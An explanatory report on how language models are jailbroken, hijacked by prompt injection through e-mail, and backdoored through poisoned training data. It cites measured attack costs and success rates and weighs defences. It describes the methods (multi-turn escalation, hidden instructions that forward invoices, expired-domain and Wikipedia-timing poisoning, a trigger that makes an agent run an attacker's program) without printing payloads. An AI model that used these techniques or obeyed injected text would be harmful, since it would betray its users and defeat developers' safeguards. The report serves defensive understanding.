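Some attacks, such as data poisoning, take place during training, while others target the finished model. Someone who controls the model's parameters, because it is open-weight or the developer sells a fine-tuning service, can train it to stop refusing requests. A jailbreak requires only query access, the ability to send the model a prompt. Prompt injection requires what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change a document or web page that the model will later read. A company that limits who uses its assistant still can't easily limit who sends its staff e-mail that the assistant may read.

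Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A person who downloads an open-weight model can examine every parameter and use a program to search for text that makes a harmful answer more likely. Vassilev and colleagues report that some attacks developed this way also work on closed models.

NIST calls an attack by the system's main user a "direct prompting attack" and treats a jailbreak as one kind. It calls an attack by a third party "indirect prompt injection", which corresponds to "prompt injection" in the table of terms above. GAO uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to cover both. The defences differ, so a buyer who reads that a product resists prompt injection should ask which kind the seller tested.

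### Why jailbreaks work

Safety training makes a refusal the most probable answer to requests that resemble the training examples, without deleting what the model learned in pre-training. A jailbreak alters the request until a refusal is no longer the most probable answer. Vassilev and colleagues describe competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as two weaknesses that make this possible.

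Developers train a model to follow instructions, play roles and write in a requested style, but also to refuse some requests, and these objectives compete. An attacker can put a harmful request inside a task that the model would normally carry out. Role-play is the best-known example. According to GAO, developers have blocked a famous version in which the model plays a character who can do anything, but role-play can still succeed, especially when combined with other techniques.

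Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training covers fewer situations than the model can handle. A model learns rare languages, codes and unusual spellings from the internet, and no developer can write refusal examples for all of them. The model may therefore answer a harmful request written in a form that it understands but its safety training didn't cover. This probably helps explain the UN panel's finding about unsafe outputs in languages with little text online.

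More training examples can reduce the second weakness. The conflict between objectives is harder to remove because honest users make some of the same kinds of requests as attackers. A novelist may want help writing a convincing poisoner, and a model that refuses every dark role is less useful to her.

Many attacks develop over a conversation. In a technique called Crescendo, the user starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with one prompt and 24.68% of the time over several turns. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2.19% and 11.16%. Judged only by the single-prompt results, the two models would seem about equally safe.

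Persistence did not always help attackers, since attacks on three Amazon models succeeded less often over several turns than in one. The success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on than with it off. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in showing that the risk is serious, but these comparisons between models and settings don't obviously serve that interest.

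Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. One model rewrites a request, the target model answers, and another model checks whether the answer is harmful enough. The loop repeats until an answer passes that check. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

### How much effort does a jailbreak take?

The UK institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a range of malicious requests to the same model. Finding one is more informative than getting a single harmful answer, because someone planning an attack would need help with many steps.

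The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the earlier system. For the later one, they had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as much effort.

This is real progress, but it compares only two systems, with one successful search on each. A second team might have needed three hours or 20. The testers also gained experience between the two tests, so the comparison may understate how much the safeguards improved. Despite this progress, the institute had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the answers they produced were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

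Progress was also uneven. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the time ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours.

Davies concludes that a model's resistance to attack depends more on investment in defences than on its general ability. He cites a public competition in which people attacked many models. Scores on GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). One benchmark is a crude measure of ability, so the difference between five hours and 10 minutes on the same model is better evidence. Ability was the same in both tests, but the developer had put more work into defending one subject.

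The institute also found jailbreaks for newer models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. Developers report a model's tests and safeguards at release in a document called a system card. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

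The seven-hour test concerned biology, while the six-hour test in 2026 concerned cybersecurity, where safeguards are harder to design because defenders and criminals ask many of the same questions. The shorter time therefore doesn't mean that defences have become weaker.

#### The price of a jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. It broke known jailbreaks into their components, built a program that recombines them, and then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. The estimates assume that the attacker uses this program.

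| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the fields tested; $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

This comparison is fairer than developers' own reports because every model faced the same attacks under the same conditions. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence, so the makers of the weaker models could close much of the gap with methods their competitors already use.

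The high figures are less certain because they apply to an attacker who relies on FAR.AI's program. "More than $14,000" is best read as a measure of resistance to one kind of automated search. FAR.AI says that an expert could find many more jailbreaks. The institute's attack on GPT-5.5 took six hours, which would cost $1,200 if an expert charged $200 an hour. Its results for GPT-5.6 also suggest that expert attacks can cost less than the high figures, although OpenAI had fixed those attacks before FAR.AI's test.

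### How a hostile e-mail hijacks an assistant

A jailbreaker wants the forbidden answer. The victim of a prompt injection usually wants nothing unusual. Suppose an office worker has an assistant that can read and send e-mail:

1. The worker asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages.
2. The software fetches the messages and puts them into one prompt, together with the developer's instructions and the worker's request.
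3. One message, from a stranger, contains a passage written for the assistant. It asks for copies of recent invoices to go to an outside address. The stranger may have hidden the passage in text that people don't see.
4. If the passage resembles a legitimate instruction closely enough, the model's most probable continuation includes a command to forward the invoices.
5. The software carries out the command, because the assistant has permission to send e-mail.
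6. The worker receives an accurate summary and notices nothing.

The stranger took the data without logging in, stealing a password or breaking any encryption. The attack needed a message from outside, access to private data and a way to send that data out. Removing any one of these would have stopped the theft.

An attacker could also put instructions in the same place to make the assistant write a false summary or to tell it not to use its search function. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a possible worm, in which the message makes the assistant send copies of the message to everyone in the worker's address book.

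### Can a model separate instructions from data?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that prompt injection may never be fully removed. The title refers to an old attack on databases that use the command language SQL. Careless websites used to insert visitors' text directly into SQL commands, so a visitor could type SQL in the surname box and make the database reveal its contents.

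Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because nothing in next-token prediction marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to read. Developers can put labels around untrusted text or train the model to give priority to its user's instructions. Both help, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the untrusted text, because the labels are only more tokens and the training only changes probabilities.

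David C therefore compares a model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Designers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

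Current models receive instructions and information through the same channel, with no strict boundary between them, so there is no guarantee that they will resist every attack. We can't infer from this how often attacks will work, and a model might resist nearly all of them. People also receive instructions and information through the same channel, and some fall for fraudulent e-mails. Banks still employ people, but limit what one employee can do alone.

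#### Designs that restrict untrusted text

Some designers accept the NCSC's diagnosis and enforce the boundary in ordinary software instead of in the model. A simple rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between two programmers, is that a model's permissions should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's message may not send e-mail from the worker's account, because the stranger may not do so.

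*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, proposes a more flexible design. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfil it. A second model processes the untrusted messages but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a security policy. In the invoice example, the stranger's text never reaches the model that writes the program.

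The researchers tested this system in AgentDojo, the simulated office described earlier, where it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. That is a moderate reduction in exchange for protection that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

The protection covers actions but not everything the user reads, so a hostile message can still cause the software to summarize it falsely. The design also suits some tasks poorly. If the worker says "do whatever the client asks in her latest e-mail", the client's text has to determine the action, and the software can't distinguish a reasonable request from a fraudulent one unless somebody writes a policy for it.

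### How often does prompt injection succeed?

How well an agent resists hijacking depends heavily on the attacker. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, published results from hijacking tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, again using AgentDojo. The strongest attack included in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. A developer that had tested only the standard attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk.

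Repetition matters as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($1-0.99^{100}$). Reducing the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance.

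Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that resists one message will probably resist a near copy, so repetition helps less than the formula suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than one who repeats the same attack. In the US tests, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had succeeded independently with a probability of 57%, the rate after 25 would have been almost 100%, so some of the malicious tasks must have failed nearly every time.

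An attacker who doesn't care which victims fall for the attack needs only one attempt per victim. The same e-mail can go to 100,000 assistants at once, and if it worked 1% of the time, it would hijack about 1,000 of them.

#### What developers report

Newer models resist prompt injection much better in their developers' own tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives these success rates for attacks on agents that use a web browser:

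| Model | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0.00% |

The extra safeguards reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 11. Switching to Mythos Preview had a much larger effect, since even without the safeguards it was safer than Opus 4.6 with them. This casts some doubt on the finding that a model's general ability has little to do with its resistance to attack. However, the table doesn't show whether greater ability caused the improvement, because Anthropic may also have trained the newer model specifically against prompt injection.

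Claude Opus 5, a later model, did about as well. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of thumb from the section on reliability, zero successful attacks in 129 independent trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The headline is therefore stronger than the evidence. Real attackers might also use better attacks than the testers did.

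Gray Swan's broader test supports this caution. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent and every case equally difficult, the Opus 5 rate would rise to about 13% after 100 attempts.

For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's behaviour, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts in each scenario. If 0.41% is the success rate per attempt, an attacker would still have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, nearly all scenarios withstood all 200. Developers should state which they mean.

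These figures show a large improvement, but only in Anthropic's models and mostly on tests Anthropic chose. A deployer using another company's model can't assume the same rates, as CAISI's results for DeepSeek showed.

### What do the defences cost?

Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off between robustness and performance. At the extreme, a developer could prevent every jailbreak by making a model that refuses everything. Some changes improve robustness or performance without reducing the other, but once a developer has made all of these, any further gain in security makes the model less useful.

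#### Refusal training

Refusal training adds little to the cost of running a model because it needs no extra software, but it can also make the model refuse honest users. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also wrongly refused more harmless ones.

#### Input and output filters

A filter is usually a separate model that reads the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks what looks dangerous. Developers can update it without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company deliberately made Fable 5's filters cautious. The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. When they intervened, they passed the query to the weaker Opus 4.8.

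When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless sessions. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 95 malicious sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags will be false alarms.

Filters can also worsen a model's performance without causing a refusal. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same parameters, but Fable has stricter filters. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, because the filters interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. The fallback model, which receives requests that the filters redirect, can also be a weak point. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests worked on the fallback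 model.

A filter shares some of the main model's weaknesses. If the filter is less capable than the main model, an attacker may be able to get past it with a language or code that only the main model understands. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword an instruction in too many ways to list.

Developers can recover some of the lost usefulness by checking who the user is. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is identical to Fable 5.2 except that it has fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This helps established organisations more than independent researchers or small charities that can't easily prove their purpose, and it makes vetted accounts more valuable to thieves.

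#### Limited permissions

Restricting an assistant's permissions is the strongest defence against prompt injection because it works even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. An assistant without a tool for sending messages can't send a user's invoices to the attacker. Read-only access, a list of approved recipients and a separate account for the agent also limit the damage.

Limiting an agent's permissions takes away some of the convenience people wanted it for. An assistant that can write only to colleagues can't reply to a new customer. The seven-point loss in the AgentDojo experiment is one estimate of the effect, but the loss might be close to zero for an office with simpler work and much larger for one that deals mainly with strangers. Limiting permissions does little against jailbreaks of a chatbot, because the harmful product is the text itself.

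#### Human approval

A person can stop an action that the model should not have proposed if they check it properly. But if an agent takes 200 actions a day and each check takes 15 seconds, approval takes 50 minutes, and most people will start approving actions without checking them long before the end. Over-trust in the model makes this worse, as it does with ordinary errors.

Asking users to approve only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments or messages to new addresses, takes less of their time and keeps requests rare enough that they can consider each one carefully. The request should also come from ordinary software and show the real recipient and attachment, because a description written by the model may already reflect the attacker's instructions.

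#### Account bans

Developers can watch for repeated attempts and close the accounts responsible. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker whose account is closed after 10 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding, compared with 63% for one who can make 100. A search that uses several hundred thousand prompts, as FAR.AI's did, would be hard to hide from a developer that looks for it.

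Account bans work best when accounts are hard to get, because determined attackers can open new ones. Bans also require the developer to keep and examine records of conversations, which reduces users' privacy somewhat, and they can lock out security researchers whose work looks like an attack. Bans cannot stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

Account bans are also badly suited to prompt injection, because the malicious command comes from the victim's account and the person who wrote the hostile e-mail may not have one. The victim's employer can still use the logs to notice an unusual series of failed actions and then block the sender.

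### Is any current system immune?

In December 2025 GAO stated that "no current generative AI systems are immune" to malicious use. It based this on research by NIST and others, and on examples such as a new system. Researchers said they had bypassed that system's safeguards one day after its release. GAO ran no tests for that publication, but its covert tests of four chatbots in 2026 were consistent with the conclusion.

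Later results don't show that even the best-defended models are immune to jailbreaks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that this doesn't certify either model as secure. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic calls breaking its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Developers have an incentive to claim immunity if they can, so this admission carries some weight.

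Theoretical results also suggest that some attacks will always get through. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting a manipulated input is as hard as classifying it correctly despite the manipulation, so adding a detector doesn't make the problem easier. Another proof shows that no detector can always separate inputs that resemble a model's training data from those that don't if the two kinds overlap. Similarly, if a toxicology student and a poisoner type the same question, no filter can tell them apart from the text alone.

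These results come from a general theory of machine learning and don't prove that every chatbot has a jailbreak that someone could find in practice. Vassilev and colleagues say only that full robustness may be impossible "without additional assumptions". Mathematical verification could in principle provide guarantees, as it does for some aircraft software, but it is not yet practical for models of this size.

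A designer can make an additional assumption true by limiting what the system can do. A model with no access to private files can't leak them, and software that ignores every command except "show the opening hours" can't carry out a stranger's payment. A determined user may still get such a system to write something offensive. GAO's statement holds for general-purpose assistants, but it is not a reason for a buyer to treat a narrow tool as equally exposed.

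It also does not distinguish between a model that costs $24 to break and one that resists a $14,000 search. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong but imperfect safeguards can give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The amount of time depends on which capable model within attackers' reach has the weakest safeguards. In FAR.AI's test, a criminal who gave up on Fable 5 could have broken Grok 4.5 for $58.

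## How can an attacker corrupt a model through its training data?

Data poisoning alters the model itself, unlike a jailbreak, which leaves the same safeguards in place for the next user. An attacker who gets the right text into the training data can change how the model behaves for all its users without sending it a prompt.

Attackers have several ways in:

- **Web pages.** Most pre-training text comes from the public web. An attacker can publish pages, edit a wiki, comment on other people's sites, or buy a web address that its owner has given up.
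- **Bought or contributed data.** Developers license datasets and pay contractors to write examples, and a contractor may be dishonest or careless.
- **User feedback.** A system that learns from its users also learns from hostile ones. GAO gives the example of a chatbot that learned from conversations on a social media platform and soon became known for offensive replies.
- **Fine-tuning sets.** A company that adapts a model to its own work may train it on customer messages or public code, which outsiders can write.
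- **Downloaded models.** A deployer that starts from someone else's model inherits whatever its training put there. Anyone can also alter an open-weight model and upload the result under a similar name.

An attacker can use training data to make a model worse at everything or to change its answers on one subject. Mislabelling many training examples, for instance, can cause general degradation, which developers have a good chance of noticing because benchmark scores fall. Targeted poisoning can change something as specific as which of two aircraft makers the model recommends.

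A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The trigger can be a word, a sentence, a writing style or a pattern in an image too faint for people to see, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

### The $60 attack

In 2024 GAO warned that poisoning a model can be as simple as buying a few expired domains from known data sources. The example comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023).

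Many large image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on it downloads the pictures from the original sites. Some site owners stop paying for their domain names. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain can put any picture at the listed address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets that picture with the old caption.

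Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. They bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, returned error messages instead of pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate simulation on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model then misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time.

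They also found a way to poison training data taken from Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker can estimate to within about half an hour when a given article will be copied and edit it just before. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but the snapshot will still contain the edit. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles, but said Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably prevent an attack on that scale.

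The $60 estimate is now largely out of date. It used 2023 prices and applied to datasets published as lists of web addresses, and six of the ten datasets have since adopted the defence the researchers recommended.

### Do larger models need more poison?

Researchers used to measure poisoned text as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly poisoned 0.1% of the data. For a large model, 0.1% is a lot of text, so a large training set seemed to offer some protection.

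Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

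Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

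#### Why a fixed number favours the attacker

Suppose an attacker had to control a fixed share $f$ of a dataset with $D$ tokens, and each poisoned document had $\ell$ tokens. The number of documents needed would be

$$n = \frac{fD}{\ell}$$

which grows in proportion to the dataset. In the experiment, $n$ stayed at about 250 while $D$ grew. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares the two assumptions.

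| Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (the 600-million-parameter model) | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion (the 13-billion-parameter model) | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion (hypothetical) | About 6 million | 0.000004% |

One person can write 250 documents in a few weeks, or in minutes with a language model, but would struggle to place 6 million in a training dataset. A larger dataset also draws on more pages that strangers can edit, so an attacker has more opportunities to insert documents without needing to insert more of them.

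The last row is an extrapolation, because the experiment stopped at 260 billion tokens. The number may not be constant under other conditions either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far training has progressed and on the model's size.

#### What the gibberish test leaves open

Producing gibberish does little harm, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it in a pre-trained model without further training. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safeguards, and that nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for these behaviours. The main experiment ended before post-training, which might have removed the backdoor.

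In a smaller experiment in the same study that did involve harmful behaviour, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service. But an attacker can add text to the public web far more easily than to a developer's fine-tuning data.

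### How much poison would get through?

Anthropic argues that attackers have more trouble getting text into a training set than writing enough of it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on other people's websites. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive on which many training sets draw, and simulated what would happen to a hostile comment:

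1. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
2. On 71.9% of those, the comment was still there after software had extracted the page's text.
3. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented training set.

Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set, which automated commenting software could do. Skipping pages that have no comment section would raise the chance of success to about 4% per page, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough.

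Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it is. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, so spam filters and moderators had no chance to block their comments. The comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have much less effect. An attacker also can't use advertisements to put text on thousands of sites at once, because Common Crawl saves each page before the advertisements load.

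### Does the poison survive post-training?

Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that three of their four attacks measurably persisted after post-training, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Two studies from 2026 differ on what happens as models grow.

Graf and colleagues trained models on data that included comments favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a model trained without them. After post-training on clean data, the difference was 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the difference fell less, from 18.6 points to 7.4.

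Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a backdoor. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as forum answers and notes on software changes. These documents included, as fact, the claim that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. The command downloads a program from the attacker's website and runs it, so the attacker can change what the program does at any time.

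The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on Anthropic's own computers. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once. The success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

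Allowing 32 attempts makes the figures look more dramatic. If attempts were independent, an agent that issued the command only 8% of the time would have about a 93% chance of issuing it at least once in 32 attempts. But an attacker may need only one success, and a busy agent will meet the same kind of path many times.

The disagreement may arise because clean post-training contains many ordinary questions and answers, which can erase a general preference, but no examples of what to do when the trigger appears. The form of the poisoned data also matters. When Hu and colleagues used sample conversations instead of factual statements, the rate for their largest model dropped from 92.7% to 3.2%.

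Their result also limits what anyone can conclude from the figure of 250. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of test requests. This came from a single training run, but it suggests that a dangerous backdoor takes far more poisoned documents than one that produces gibberish. Nobody has published a test of such a backdoor in a model the size of today's leading ones, and the two opposing trends make it risky to guess the result.

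### What has happened outside the laboratory?

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain attack by searching two datasets, including copies of LAION-400M from up to August 2022, for sites that had changed both owner and images. They found only a domain trader who had replaced the images with advertisements. The search covered one method and ended four years ago, so it provides little evidence about attacks since then.

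People have tried to influence training data. GAO mentions a tool built to protect certain copyrights by poisoning images. It also describes a social media chatbot that learned from conversations and that a crowd of users corrupted. The best-measured influence on language models is the state-scripted news that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese web data. Its effect on the models' answers resembles that of targeted poisoning, even if the text was meant for human readers.

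Researchers created all the backdoors described above by poisoning the models themselves. No case has been confirmed in a widely used model, but this is only mildly reassuring, because victims of a well-made backdoor would have no reason to look for one.

### Which defences would catch it?

#### Checks that data has not changed

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. If a dataset lists a checksum beside each address, anyone downloading it can discard every picture that doesn't match. This stops the expired-domain attack, but only if the checksum is computed from the picture itself. GAO describes the safeguard as a way to verify the addresses, which would not be enough, because an address stays the same when its domain changes hands.

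Checksums also reject images with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. The rest often differed because a site had resized or re-encoded the picture. A strict check would have discarded about 62% of the available images, which gives developers a reason to switch it off. Two older datasets did include checksums, but almost none of the available download programs verified them.

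The fullest official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published in May 2025 with their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that publishers digitally sign their datasets, that anyone who revises the data sign the revision, and that organisations keep a tamper-proof record of where all the data came from.

A signature proves who released a dataset and that nobody has altered it since, but a publisher can still sign poisoned pages it collected unknowingly. Records of origin make it easier to remove a bad source once someone has identified it. However, they usually track whole pages, so a hostile comment on a respected newspaper's website would be recorded as coming from the newspaper.

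Ordinary web crawls have no trusted original to check the data against. The agencies suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many sites. This makes an attack harder, but the same rule applied to text would also remove rare facts, which models already handle poorly. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check such data not to use it.

#### Filters and anomaly detection

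Filters remove documents that look harmful or badly written, and anomaly detection looks for statistical outliers. Both should work well against pages of random tokens, but they work less well against readable prose like Hu and colleagues' fake technical notes. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, pages with hostile comments passed the filters almost as often as pages with their original comments (5.5% versus 7.2%). Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

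Filtering is even harder when an attacker needs only a small, fixed number of malicious documents in the training set. If that number is 250 and a filter catches 99% of malicious documents, the attacker can submit 25,000 to get 250 past it.

The agencies also recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, so that the model "forgets" it. The October 2025 experiment, published five months later, casts doubt on this, because 20 times as much clean text did not protect the larger models. Souly and colleagues did find that continuing to train on only clean text after the poisoned data slowly weakened a backdoor, though they don't claim to know how long this training would take. The order of the data may therefore matter more than the amount.

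#### Tests for backdoors

Benchmarks rarely contain the trigger, and Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the clean ones after pre-training. More specialised detection methods examine a model's parameters or compare its behaviour on a small set of trusted examples. These methods require access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a closed model can't use them.

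Anthropic argues that defenders still have an advantage, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text first and the developer can then examine both the data and the model. This holds for a developer that keeps its data and examines both carefully, but a deployer usually has only the finished model, not the training data.

Deployers can limit what a backdoor can do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and giving it as few permissions as possible, which also protects against prompt injection. An agent that can't download programs from unknown websites can't carry out their attack, even if it has the backdoor. But these measures can't correct a biased recommendation or a subtle flaw in code the model writes.

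### Is it safe to build on a downloaded model?

A company that downloads a model inherits the results of training it did not supervise. A checksum or signature can show whether the file was altered after the developer released it, but not whether the developer was honest or used clean data. The agencies advise buyers to ask for formal certification that a model contains no known compromised data. Even an honest certificate doesn't cover poisoned data that nobody has discovered.

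In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

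The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American networks bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen argue a model is even harder to trace, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

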